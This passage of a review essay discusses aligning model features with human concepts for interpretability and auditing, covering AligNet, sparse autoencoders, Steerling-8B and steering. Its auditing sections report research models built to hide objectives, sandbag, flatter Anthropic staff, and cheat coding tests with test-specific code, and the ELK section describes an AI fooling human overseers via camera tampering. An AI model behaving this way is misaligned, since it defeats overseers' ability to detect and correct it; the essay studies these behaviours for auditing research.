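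The gains were smaller on fine-grained questions. DINOv2, for example, rose from 57.7% to 62.2%, against human agreement of 65.92%. Even this gain is slightly surprising, because the questions in THINGS are mostly about broad differences. On class-boundary questions, most of the models were already near the human figure of 89%, and all reached 93–94%.

After training, the students' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with people's, which Muttenthaler and colleagues measured by how long people took to answer. On coarse-grained questions, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

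### One-shot learning and robustness

A network that arranges things as people do might need fewer examples to learn a new human category. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with one-shot learning, in which a simple classifier gets one labelled image for each category and sorts the rest using the network's activations. They tried four models on ten sets of images, and fitting the models to human judgements improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. On a set of pet breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

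Most of this improvement probably has little to do with human concepts. Student models that copied the unadjusted teacher gained nearly as much, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the one-shot gains largely to the teacher and the distillation method. The human judgements added a small but consistent benefit.

The evidence that human judgements help is somewhat stronger on BREEDS, a group of tests in which the training and test images come from different subtypes of a category. A model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Every student improved on these tests. SigLIP-So400m also improved when it was trained as a student itself, although it could hardly gain by copying its own unadjusted judgements. A network that started from random parameters and learned only from AligNet did as well as the pretrained students on two of the four tests. But its accuracy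 on one-shot ImageNet classification was only 27%, against 56% for SigLIP, so similarity judgements can't replace ordinary training.

Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. Results were mixed for corrupted images and for drawings and sculptures, on which the SigLIP students got slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on unfamiliar images and sometimes lost accuracy. The practical benefit may therefore shrink as models improve, unless the teacher improves too.

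### From similar judgements to understandable features

People involved in this work often claim that it also makes models easier to interpret. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) quotes Andrew Lampinen, one of AligNet's developers, as saying that it makes models' representations "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". But Levels and THINGS compare whole activations and don't test whether anyone can understand an individual feature.

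Matching human similarity judgements doesn't necessarily make a network's neurons interpretable. Rotating the activation space changes every neuron's behaviour but leaves all the similarities the same, so the part of AligNet's loss that compares student and teacher doesn't depend on whether the student's neurons are interpretable. Like network B in the opening section, a student could match human ratings exactly without having any interpretable neurons.

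A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it looks for directions rather than neurons, and rotating the space would only rotate the directions it found. A space with human-like distances could still be easier for an SAE to break up into directions that people understand. Things that people group together would be neighbours, so a feature that covered a neighbourhood would cover a human category.

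Similar judgements can also have different causes. A person might pair a lemon with a banana because both are fruit, and a network might pair them because both are yellow. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences in VGG-16, an older image classifier. They took odd-one-out choices from people and from the network, then fitted a small set of dimensions to each. Every object got a positive score on a few of these dimensions. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

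Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to understand. People gave them labels such as food, technology, roundness and green, and artificial images designed to score highly on a dimension usually fitted its label. But two raters found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall than the human ones. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, or a mixture of appearance and meaning, while the human dimensions were mostly about meaning. Mahner and colleagues also compared the two sets directly and found that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones they resembled. Someone who saw only a high similarity score could miss these differences.

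### Asking people to find a feature

The direct way to test whether tuning helps is to show people the features. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, point out that researchers had mostly used agreement with human similarity judgements as a proxy for interpretability without checking it. They compared DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had tuned on human judgements. The tuning used NIGHTS, a collection of judgements about fine visual similarity, rather than AligNet.

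Colin and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 features on each model's last layer. They chose 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and took the three features that mattered most to the classification of each, which gave 1,677 trials per model. In each trial, a participant saw an artificial image and nine photographs that all strongly activated one of these features, along with heatmaps showing where in the photographs it was active. The participant then had to click where the feature should appear in a new photograph.

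The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all points on the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of points that are no more active than the clicked one, and m the same share for a point of average activity. Then

score = 50 + 50(p − m)/(1 − m) if p is at least m, and
score = 50 − 50(m − p)/m if p is less than m.

If average activity ranks at 0.7, for example, a click that ranks at 0.85 scores 75 and one at 0.35 scores 25.

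Colin and colleagues analysed responses from 119 people:

| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy | Median interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1 |
| Human-aligned DINOv2 | 95.5% | 77% | 86.8 |

The human-aligned model scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is the first direct evidence that fitting a network to human similarity judgements can make its features easier to understand. The aligned model lost seven percentage points of ImageNet accuracy, whereas AligNet usually improved its student models.

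The study can't show that the human judgements were responsible, because it has only one tuned model and no equivalent of the AligNet control. Any further training on image comparisons might have had some of the same effect. Colin and colleagues also describe the tuned model's features as confined to smaller areas and "less visually rich", and suggest that this may explain the lost accuracy. People may have found the features easier to locate partly because they contained less to understand.

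### Six models and two tasks

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a larger study from the same group, appeared in May 2026 and analyses about 13,400 responses from 377 people across six models. It first explains why earlier comparisons were unreliable. In the usual test, participants saw some images that activated a feature and some that didn't, then chose which of two new images would activate it. The researchers repeated the test but replaced the activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for one model and 54% for another, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the non-activating examples. The first model had originally led the second by 83% to 80%, but it fell behind when scores were measured from these baselines.

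The new study uses the clicking task, in which participants locate a feature, and adds a second task, in which they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the parts of the images that activate the feature most, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

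Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which learn from large and varied collections of images for use in many tasks. All but ViT-S are about the same size.

| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
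| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

On both tasks, all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. The differences in plausibility look tiny because the scale is narrow. Even descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19.

ViT-B scored 86.0, almost the same as the human-aligned DINOv2's 86.8, although ViT-B had no training on similarity judgements. It did learn from human category names, so its result is at least as consistent with labels helping as with similarity judgements helping. It may also have had an advantage because the test used the features that mattered most for sorting ImageNet photographs into ImageNet categories, the task that supervised vision models usually learn.

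The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps too. The study rescored the same clicks using a second method of locating where a feature is active. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The low scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 are better supported than the claim that foundation models in general are harder to understand. The ranking depended less on the SAEs. When the researchers trained a second SAE for each model and kept only the features that appeared in both, no model's score changed by more than 3.3 points.

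### Confidence in misread features

Of the six models, participants were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68. But it came last on two of the three measures of how well they understood its features, the clicking task and agreement, and second to last on the third, plausibility. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also gives examples of individual features that people named confidently but wrongly, and of others that they named correctly but with little confidence.

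The models' average confidence scores are close together, so ranking the models by confidence may not mean much. CLIP's rating of a description is also an imperfect test of whether the description is right, but the agreement scores don't depend on CLIP. If several people are confident about a feature but describe it differently, they are unlikely to all be right. An inspector's feeling of having understood a feature is therefore weak evidence, and it is worth asking the inspector to predict something.

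DINOv2 is an awkward case for the field because, according to the paper, other researchers have used its features as a reference for interpretable representations.

### Coarse similarity, fine similarity and locality

In the six-model study, models that agreed more with people on coarse similarity also had more understandable features. With similarity measured on THINGS, the correlation was 0.84 for the clicking task and 0.85 for both plausibility and agreement. On the coarse-grained questions from Levels, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not statistically significant. Agreement with people on fine similarity was not significantly related to any of the measures.

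Six models are very few for this kind of analysis. A correlation across six points must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the study compared nine properties with three measures of interpretability, which gives 27 chances for a spurious result. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre) lists the coarse similarity scores for the same six models, so the main result is easy to check. The larger paper's figure of 0.84 is the ordinary correlation between the scores, although the paper calls it a rank correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, and one at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten.

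The small sample also weakens the claim in the paper's title. The correlation between plausibility and performance on one standard task, dividing an image into labelled regions, was −0.77, which just missed statistical significance. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore poor evidence that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

There is a more serious problem with the result for coarse similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured agreement with THINGS for four of these types of model before tuning, and they found the opposite order:

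| Model | Where | THINGS (Colin and colleagues) | THINGS (Muttenthaler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6% | 34.9% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9% | 51.2% |

With the figures in the last column, the models that agree most with people have the least understandable features, without exception. Part of the explanation may be that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their own supervised models, while the interpretability study used models from a public library. But the two figures for DINOv2 also differ by nine points, which suggests the groups measured agreement differently. Until someone resolves this, I wouldn't rely on the correlation with coarse similarity.

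Locality has a stronger correlation with interpretability than any kind of similarity does. A feature is local if its activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measures this for a heatmap x of n pixels as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an image of four pixels, H is 0 if all four are equally active, 0.59 if two are, and 1 if only one is. Average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking task, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

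Local features probably score higher because they are easier to understand, since an eye or a wheel gives people something definite to point at and name. Lucky clicks on small targets don't explain the difference. A random click would score 75 − 50m on average, where m is the rank of average activity. That is 40 when m is 0.7 and only 30 when m is 0.9, as it might be for a very local feature. Plausibility might still favour local features, because the researchers scored descriptions against small crops around the most active point, but the results were similar when they used whole images.

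Locality might also explain the result for the human-aligned DINOv2. That model learned from fine-grained judgements, and across the six models, agreement with such judgements shows no relationship with interpretability. Both findings could hold, because the six models all scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on NIGHTS, and a real effect might not show up in such a narrow range. The tuned model scored far higher, at 95.5%. But tuning also made its features more local, and this alone could have made them easier to find. If so, developers could train for locality directly, without human judgements. DINOv3's developers did train for locality, and DINOv3 scored higher than DINOv2 in both studies with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, although the difference was not significant in the smaller study.

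Locality would help less with many of the concepts an auditor might care about. A wheel occupies one part of a photograph, but "indoors" describes the whole scene, and deception in a text may not be in any particular word. A model could do well on the clicking task because its features are small and still have no understandable feature for anything abstract.

Neither interpretability study tested a model tuned with AligNet, though the larger one recommends training on odd-one-out judgements to make features more understandable. Comparing AligNet's coarse-grained training with its control, which used an unadjusted teacher, would be a better experiment than either study could run. Researchers could give people the *where* and *what* tasks for both versions of the same model and compare features that are equally local. If the AligNet version's features were still easier to understand, the human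 judgements would be the likely reason.

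## What matched features would let an auditor check

An auditor examines an AI model for problems that its developers missed or its users can't see. The natural way to start is by testing the model's behaviour, but two models can behave alike for different reasons. For example, two models may both recommend refusing a loan to an applicant with large debts, one because of the debts and the other because of the applicant's postcode. Tests will reveal the difference only if they include applicants for whom the two reasons lead to different recommendations. A model may also behave misleadingly during tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

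An auditor might be able to tell whether an applicant's gender mattered by looking inside the model. But a network's activations are lists of numbers, so somebody has to translate them into human terms. The case for matching features to named concepts is that training would supply this translation in advance.

### The translation problem

In the best-known statement of the problem, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

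*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. The video would look perfect, but the predictor would have to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict the video correctly, so it would contain the information people need.

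An obvious solution is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the training examples have to be easy ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on them:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which description covers it.
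- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever the person would be right, which includes all the easy examples, so they have the same loss on those examples. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the auditor most needs the truth. Mistakes in the training answers give the human simulator a lower loss. If people get 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, a perfect direct translator disagrees with 1% of the training data and a perfect human simulator disagrees with none of it. Nothing in this procedure rules out the human simulator, though the argument doesn't show that training would produce it.

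A forum post, *core assumptions of elk*, points out that the ELK problem assumes some overlap between human and machine concepts. If the predictor had nothing that corresponded to a diamond, there would be nothing to translate. *Prizes for ELK proposals* treats severe mismatches between the two sets of concepts as an especially hard case. Building human concepts into the network would avoid such mismatches, because the network would have to compute with them from the start. It would also tie the explanation to the prediction, because the rest of the network would use the same features the auditor reads.

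However, built-in concepts don't get rid of the human simulator, because their features are trained on labels, and a labeller can only judge what they can see. For Steerling-8B, the language model with 33,732 named concepts, other language models chose the labels by reading passages of text. A "deception" feature trained this way learns to detect text that a reader would associate with deception. But the auditor wants to know whether the model is deceiving its user, and no reader would label the most successful deception as deceptive. This hardly matters for a concept like baseball, since readers can easily recognize a passage about it. Matched features are least trustworthy for concepts that can be present without the labeller noticing, including several that auditors care about most.

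### Reading a single decision

If the match is good, an auditor can check whether a named concept was active, how much it contributed to the output, and how much the named concepts leave unexplained. Suppose a model with Steerling's design has to choose between the words "refuse" and "approve" for a loan application. As in the "pitcher" example, each word's score is a sum of contributions from known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual. These numbers are invented:

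| Part | "Refuse" | "Approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (known) | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gender (known) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All discovered concepts | 2.7 | 2.6 | +0.1 |
| Residual | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| Total | 5.7 | 5.5 | +0.2 |

The model refused the loan because "refuse" had the higher score. The gender concept was active, but it raised both scores equally and so didn't affect the choice at this step. Income favoured approval, and the known and discovered concepts together favoured it by 0.3, but the residual reversed the decision. An auditor who saw this would find no evidence of direct discrimination, but also no explanation for the refusal.

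The auditor can test these numbers by changing the model. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, require that an explanation predict the effect of a change before anybody makes it. This is easy at the last step because the score is a sum. Setting the income concept's strength to zero, with everything else held fixed, lowers the score for "refuse" by exactly 2.0.

The zero for gender doesn't rule out an indirect effect on the decision. The applicant's gender might have affected how strongly earlier layers activated the income concept, or one of the discovered concepts might stand for an occupation that mostly women have. To find such effects, the auditor has to change the gender concept earlier in the network and see whether the decision changes.

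*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) did this with ordinary language models. The usual test for gender bias changes words such as "he" and "she" in the input and compares the outputs, but an application may contain many other clues to the applicant's gender. Cyberey and colleagues instead compared texts that the model associated more strongly with women or with men to find a direction in its activations that represented gender. They then took applications that didn't explicitly mention gender, removed each activation's existing component along that direction, and added a chosen amount of femaleness or maleness before the later layers ran.

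They tried this on simulated decisions about criminal trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. The models' predictions depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, even where changing the words had suggested little or no bias. A different way of rewording the inputs confirmed that the original word test had missed real bias. This is good evidence that testing a named concept inside a model can reveal what a standard behavioural test misses. But it also shows that an auditor who already knows which concept to test may not need a model with built-in concepts. A built-in list would still help by providing ready-to-use directions for thousands of concepts at a time.

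Steerling also lets an auditor look for training documents that resemble an output. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes harmful outputs as directly traceable to their sources in 11 billion passages of training text. In the technical paper, Madsen and colleagues claim only to retrieve the passages that the model represents most similarly to the output. They do not estimate whether those passages caused it. For example, one passage retrieved for the opening of a proof that √2 is irrational is about disproof by counterexample, which is a related topic but would not teach anyone the proof.

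### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To test whether tools help auditors, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues write that three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective. Such an audit can therefore succeed, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which tools were responsible. Researchers also can't repeat the test with the same people, who now know the answer.

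AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from made-up documents that described it. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained all of them not to. In each pair, they trained one model only on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other got the same training but also learned to avoid its earlier answers that had revealed it, which made it harder to audit.

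The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent did 16 runs on each model in each of 13 set-ups.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
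| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prescribed opening, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to write varied prompts that might provoke a revealing response, and they don't examine the model's internals. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat. Their advantage came mostly from the models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations and given the tougher training against confession, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

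The sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped little on any type of model. Across all five tools that use activations, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but fell by 3 to 4 points on those with the tougher training.

One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs each.

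Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE provided a relevant clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The features identified the topic but not what the model did with it, and a correctly named concept would have had the same limitation.

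These results don't directly test matched features, because none of the models had built-in named concepts. The SAE was also a ready-made one for Llama 3.3 70B, so it could not have learned features specific to the planted behaviours. Built-in concepts might be easier for an agent to use than this SAE's features.

Even with matched features, an auditor would miss any feature that the test prompts didn't activate. The SAE tool examined activations on 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour was to give purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped to find it. A tool that asked the model to write the user's next message did help, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on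 another. To be worth the effort in an audit, matched features would also have to outperform simple methods like this one.

### What a fixed list leaves out

The main objection to a list of concepts chosen in advance is that an auditor can use it to find only what someone foresaw. Atlas, the list used for Steerling, comes mostly from the subjects of existing documents, so it might have no entry for a new kind of failure.

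The objection is less damaging to a large vocabulary than to a checklist of known failures. Nobody would have listed "praises researchers from Anthropic" as a concept, but an auditor could find this behaviour in a model with concepts for praise and for Anthropic if the two were often active together. Named concepts could be combined to describe behaviour that nobody foresaw, as words can. But somebody has to notice the combination, and the 33,732 concepts in Atlas make about 569 million pairs.

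A different reply is that even if the list has no entry for a failure, the failure may leave traces in the part of the computation that the list can't explain. The more of the model's ordinary behaviour the list accounts for, the smaller and easier to search that remainder becomes. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built an auditing method around a version of this idea. (Their atlas has no connection with Guide Labs' Atlas.)

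They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four language models reading the same text. To audit a fifth model, they left the dictionary unchanged. They learned only a table of weights, D, that predicts the new model's activation h from z, the strengths of the shared features when the other four models read the same text. The prediction misses

r = h − Dz,

and a separate SAE trained on r produces a second list, of features that the shared dictionary could not reconstruct.

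Wu and Che tested this on versions of Mistral and Qwen with planted objectives. The models promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defended Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, or advocated belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were in conversations where the objective appeared than in similar conversations where it didn't. In all six runs, three for each model family, a feature for the planted objective ranked first.

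They also tried two existing methods on Mistral. The best feature for the objective ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together. Wu and Che's explanation is that the shared dictionary had already accounted for common vocabulary and the usual format of assistant answers, so these no longer competed with the planted objective for a place on the list.

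This supports the idea that a list can help reveal something it doesn't contain. But the test was much easier than a real audit, because the planted objective appeared in every conversation in one group and in none in the other. Anyone who could sort conversations that way would already know what the model was doing, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to find the behaviour itself. The practical gain over the older methods is also modest, since an auditor could read the first 12 features on a list in a few minutes.

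The shared dictionary also left a large remainder. On ordinary text, it failed to explain 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's. The second list for ordinary text had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. The planted objectives were also easy to notice, because a model without them would rarely mention Lunaria Mousse unprompted. But many of the behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery or agreeing with a user's mistakes, consist of familiar concepts used at the wrong time. A shared dictionary might explain those well enough to leave little trace of them in the remainder.

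Whether a feature counts as unusual depends on which models it is compared with. Wu and Che acknowledge that a flaw common to all four of their comparison models would look normal. An unusual feature also isn't necessarily a flaw. Their second list for Qwen, made without any planted objective, contained a group of political features about emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order. The four comparison models all came from Western developers, and Wu and Che note that models with training more like Qwen's might have made the same features look ordinary.

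The shared features were not built-in human concepts either. Language models described them after training, and Wu and Che treat the descriptions as hypotheses. A list of human concepts could serve the same purpose only if it accounted for enough of what a model ordinarily does.

### How much the named concepts cover in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues make coverage one of their conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. The concepts must account for at least a chosen share of each prediction, and the developer must report what the concepts leave out. Their measure, concept contribution, is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. Steerling's average concept contribution rose from 0.851 after its main training run to 0.876 after the second stage of training.

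The 0.876 figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it isn't the share of Steerling's predictions that human-named concepts explain. The tables that track this measure through training give only the combined value, but anyone who runs the model can compute the three parts separately for each token.

Some evidence suggests that the discovered concepts strongly affect the combined figure. On a smaller model, Guide Labs compared storing these concepts' directions in a full table and in a compressed one. The combined concept contribution was about 0.90 with the full table and 0.80 with the compressed one, although the known concepts matched their labels equally well in both.

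People can try to name the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50, about 0.05% of the total. An auditor would still have to search every discovered concept that nobody has interpreted, as well as the residual, so the reply that a good list leaves only a small remainder to search doesn't yet apply here.

Even the known share would be an average, which can hide what an auditor is looking for. If the residual entirely determined one token in eight and had no effect on the others, concept contribution would be 0.875. A harmful behaviour that appeared in one conversation in a thousand would barely change the figure, even if it depended entirely on the residual.

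Concepts can also account for most of a word's score without determining which word the model chooses. In the loan example, concept contribution is 88% for "refuse" and 96% for "approve", yet the residual determines the choice. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* gives an earlier figure of over 84% and concludes that the model isn't just using the residual to make its predictions. That conclusion is fair, but an auditor also needs to know whether the residual changed the decision.

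A more useful measure would compare the chosen word with the runner-up on the inputs under investigation and report the known concepts' contribution separately. For the refused loan, it would show that the known concepts favoured approval by 0.4.

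## Changing a model's behaviour through matched features

An operator who has found the concept behind a bad decision will want to change how the model uses it. Steering does this without retraining. While the model runs, the operator strengthens or weakens the matching feature, and the rest of the computation continues from the altered activation.

### How steering works

1. Choose a concept and find a direction for it in the activations of some layer.
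2. Scale the direction to length 1, giving e, and choose a strength γ.
3. As the model processes each token, replace the activation h with h + γe, or with h − γe to weaken the concept.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and read the output.

In the earlier "pitcher" example, the last layer's activation was (2.4, 0.3, 1.0), the word's weights were (2, −1, 1), and the word's score was 5.5. The baseball direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0, 0). Adding this direction to the activation at strength 2 gives (4.4, 0.3, 1.0) and raises the score to 9.5. With an SAE, researchers sometimes instead set a feature's strength to a chosen value, rebuild the activation with the decoder, and add back the residual.

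When features match named concepts, the operator should know which feature to adjust, and adjusting it should change only one thing. With an ordinary SAE, even finding the right feature is hard. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it. The first kind steer the model relatively badly, even when they look relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with the desired behaviour is also suboptimal. It suggests including other features, because the SAE may have split the concept among several.

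### Swapping one fact for another

Yang and colleagues tested the six named slots of AlignSAE by asking GPT-2 one question and steering it to answer another. They asked for the birth date of Reginald Deandre Barber, one of the people they had invented, and GPT-2 gave a date. When they added the direction of the university slot at strength 2, it answered "Wesleyan University". They counted the steering as successful only if the new answer was correct for that person.

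| Strength at layer 6 | Correct answer | Correct kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | not given |
| 2 | 85% | 96% |
| 10 | 23% | 87% |

I calculated the last column from the failures. Yang and colleagues report that 75% of failed swaps at strength 2 and 83% at strength 10 gave the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university. They take this as a sign that larger interventions select the kind of answer more reliably. But far more swaps failed at strength 10, and the share of all attempts that gave the right kind of answer fell.

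The 85% success rate is good evidence that GPT-2 uses what the slots represent. The university direction is the same for everyone, so it can't contain the name of Barber's university. Later layers must have combined it with information about Barber to retrieve the answer. At layer 0, where the slots did not separate the six kinds of fact, fewer than a tenth of swaps succeeded.

However, the setting is very simple. Each question needs one fact, GPT-2 had memorised all the facts, and an operator who wanted Barber's university could just ask for it. The answers are also too short to show whether steering would disturb the rest of a longer response.

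### Where CB-SAE's gain comes from

CB-SAE replaces an SAE's weakest features with ones for concepts the user has named. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average gain in steerability of 14.5% across three models that use images, with individual gains of 27.5%, 14.0% and 2.1%.

The middle figure appears to be a mistake. On that model, one test of steerability rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and the other from 0.177 to 0.189, gains of about 7% each. Their sum is 14%, but for the other two models the paper gives the average of the two gains. Using the average for all three models reduces the overall gain to about 12%.

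For the model with the largest gain, Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each group of features separately:

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, other features off | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added, with human names | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| All of CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

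The features with human names are the most interpretable, but they steer less well than the ones the SAE learned without them. Adding them slightly lowered average steerability, so the whole gain on this model came from deleting weak features. That gain isn't surprising, because the researchers chose which features to keep partly by their steerability.

The named features steer better than a typical feature of the original SAE, and they cover concepts that the kept features lack. An operator who needs one of those concepts would otherwise have no feature to adjust. This benefit comes from having the feature at all, rather than from a name making it steer better.

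### Amplification and suppression in Steerling-8B

To amplify a concept in Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the activations of the tokens that the model has not yet filled in, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Some directions affect the output more than others, so they set

γ = τ / peak,

where peak is the most that one unit of the direction can raise any word's score, and τ is a target they use for all concepts. If the peak is 2 for baseball and 0.5 for injury, a target of 4 gives strengths of 2 and 8.

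*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows the language model Steerling continuing an opening about "things to know before you start" with a guide to installing software. Injecting different concepts makes the model continue the same opening with text on five other subjects. Nguyen, a researcher at Guide Labs, also had a language model rate 2,000 responses covering 100 concepts. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering raised the score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

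Suppression is harder, because subtracting a direction lowers the scores of words that point along it but raises the scores of words that point the other way. Suppose an operator wants to suppress a concept for landlord and tenant law, and subtracts twice each word's alignment with it. These numbers are invented:

| Word | Original score | Alignment with concept | Plain subtraction | With ReLU gate |
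|---|---|---|---|---|
| landlord | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| lease | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| money | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| glacier | 2.0 | −1.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Plain subtraction makes "glacier" the most likely word, although it has nothing to do with the text. Madsen and colleagues saw this with a concept for publishing, where subtraction promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore apply ReLU, which turns negative alignments into zero before the subtraction:

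new score = old score − s × ReLU(alignment),

with s = 2 in the example. "Glacier" keeps its score of 2.0, and "money" becomes the most likely word.

The gate applies only to this last step. Steerling's suppression also subtracts the concept's direction from the activations in earlier layers, which could still promote unrelated words. The gated subtraction also doesn't depend on context, so it would make "lease" less likely in a sentence about leasing a car. Nguyen illustrates suppression with a tenant's question about a withheld deposit, but the ratings above and below are all for amplification.

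### A checkpoint that did not steer reliably

When Madsen and colleagues tested a late checkpoint from Steerling's main training run, they concluded that it did not steer reliably. They compared steering with a prompt that contained the concept's label and description, using 72 randomly chosen concepts:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
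| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

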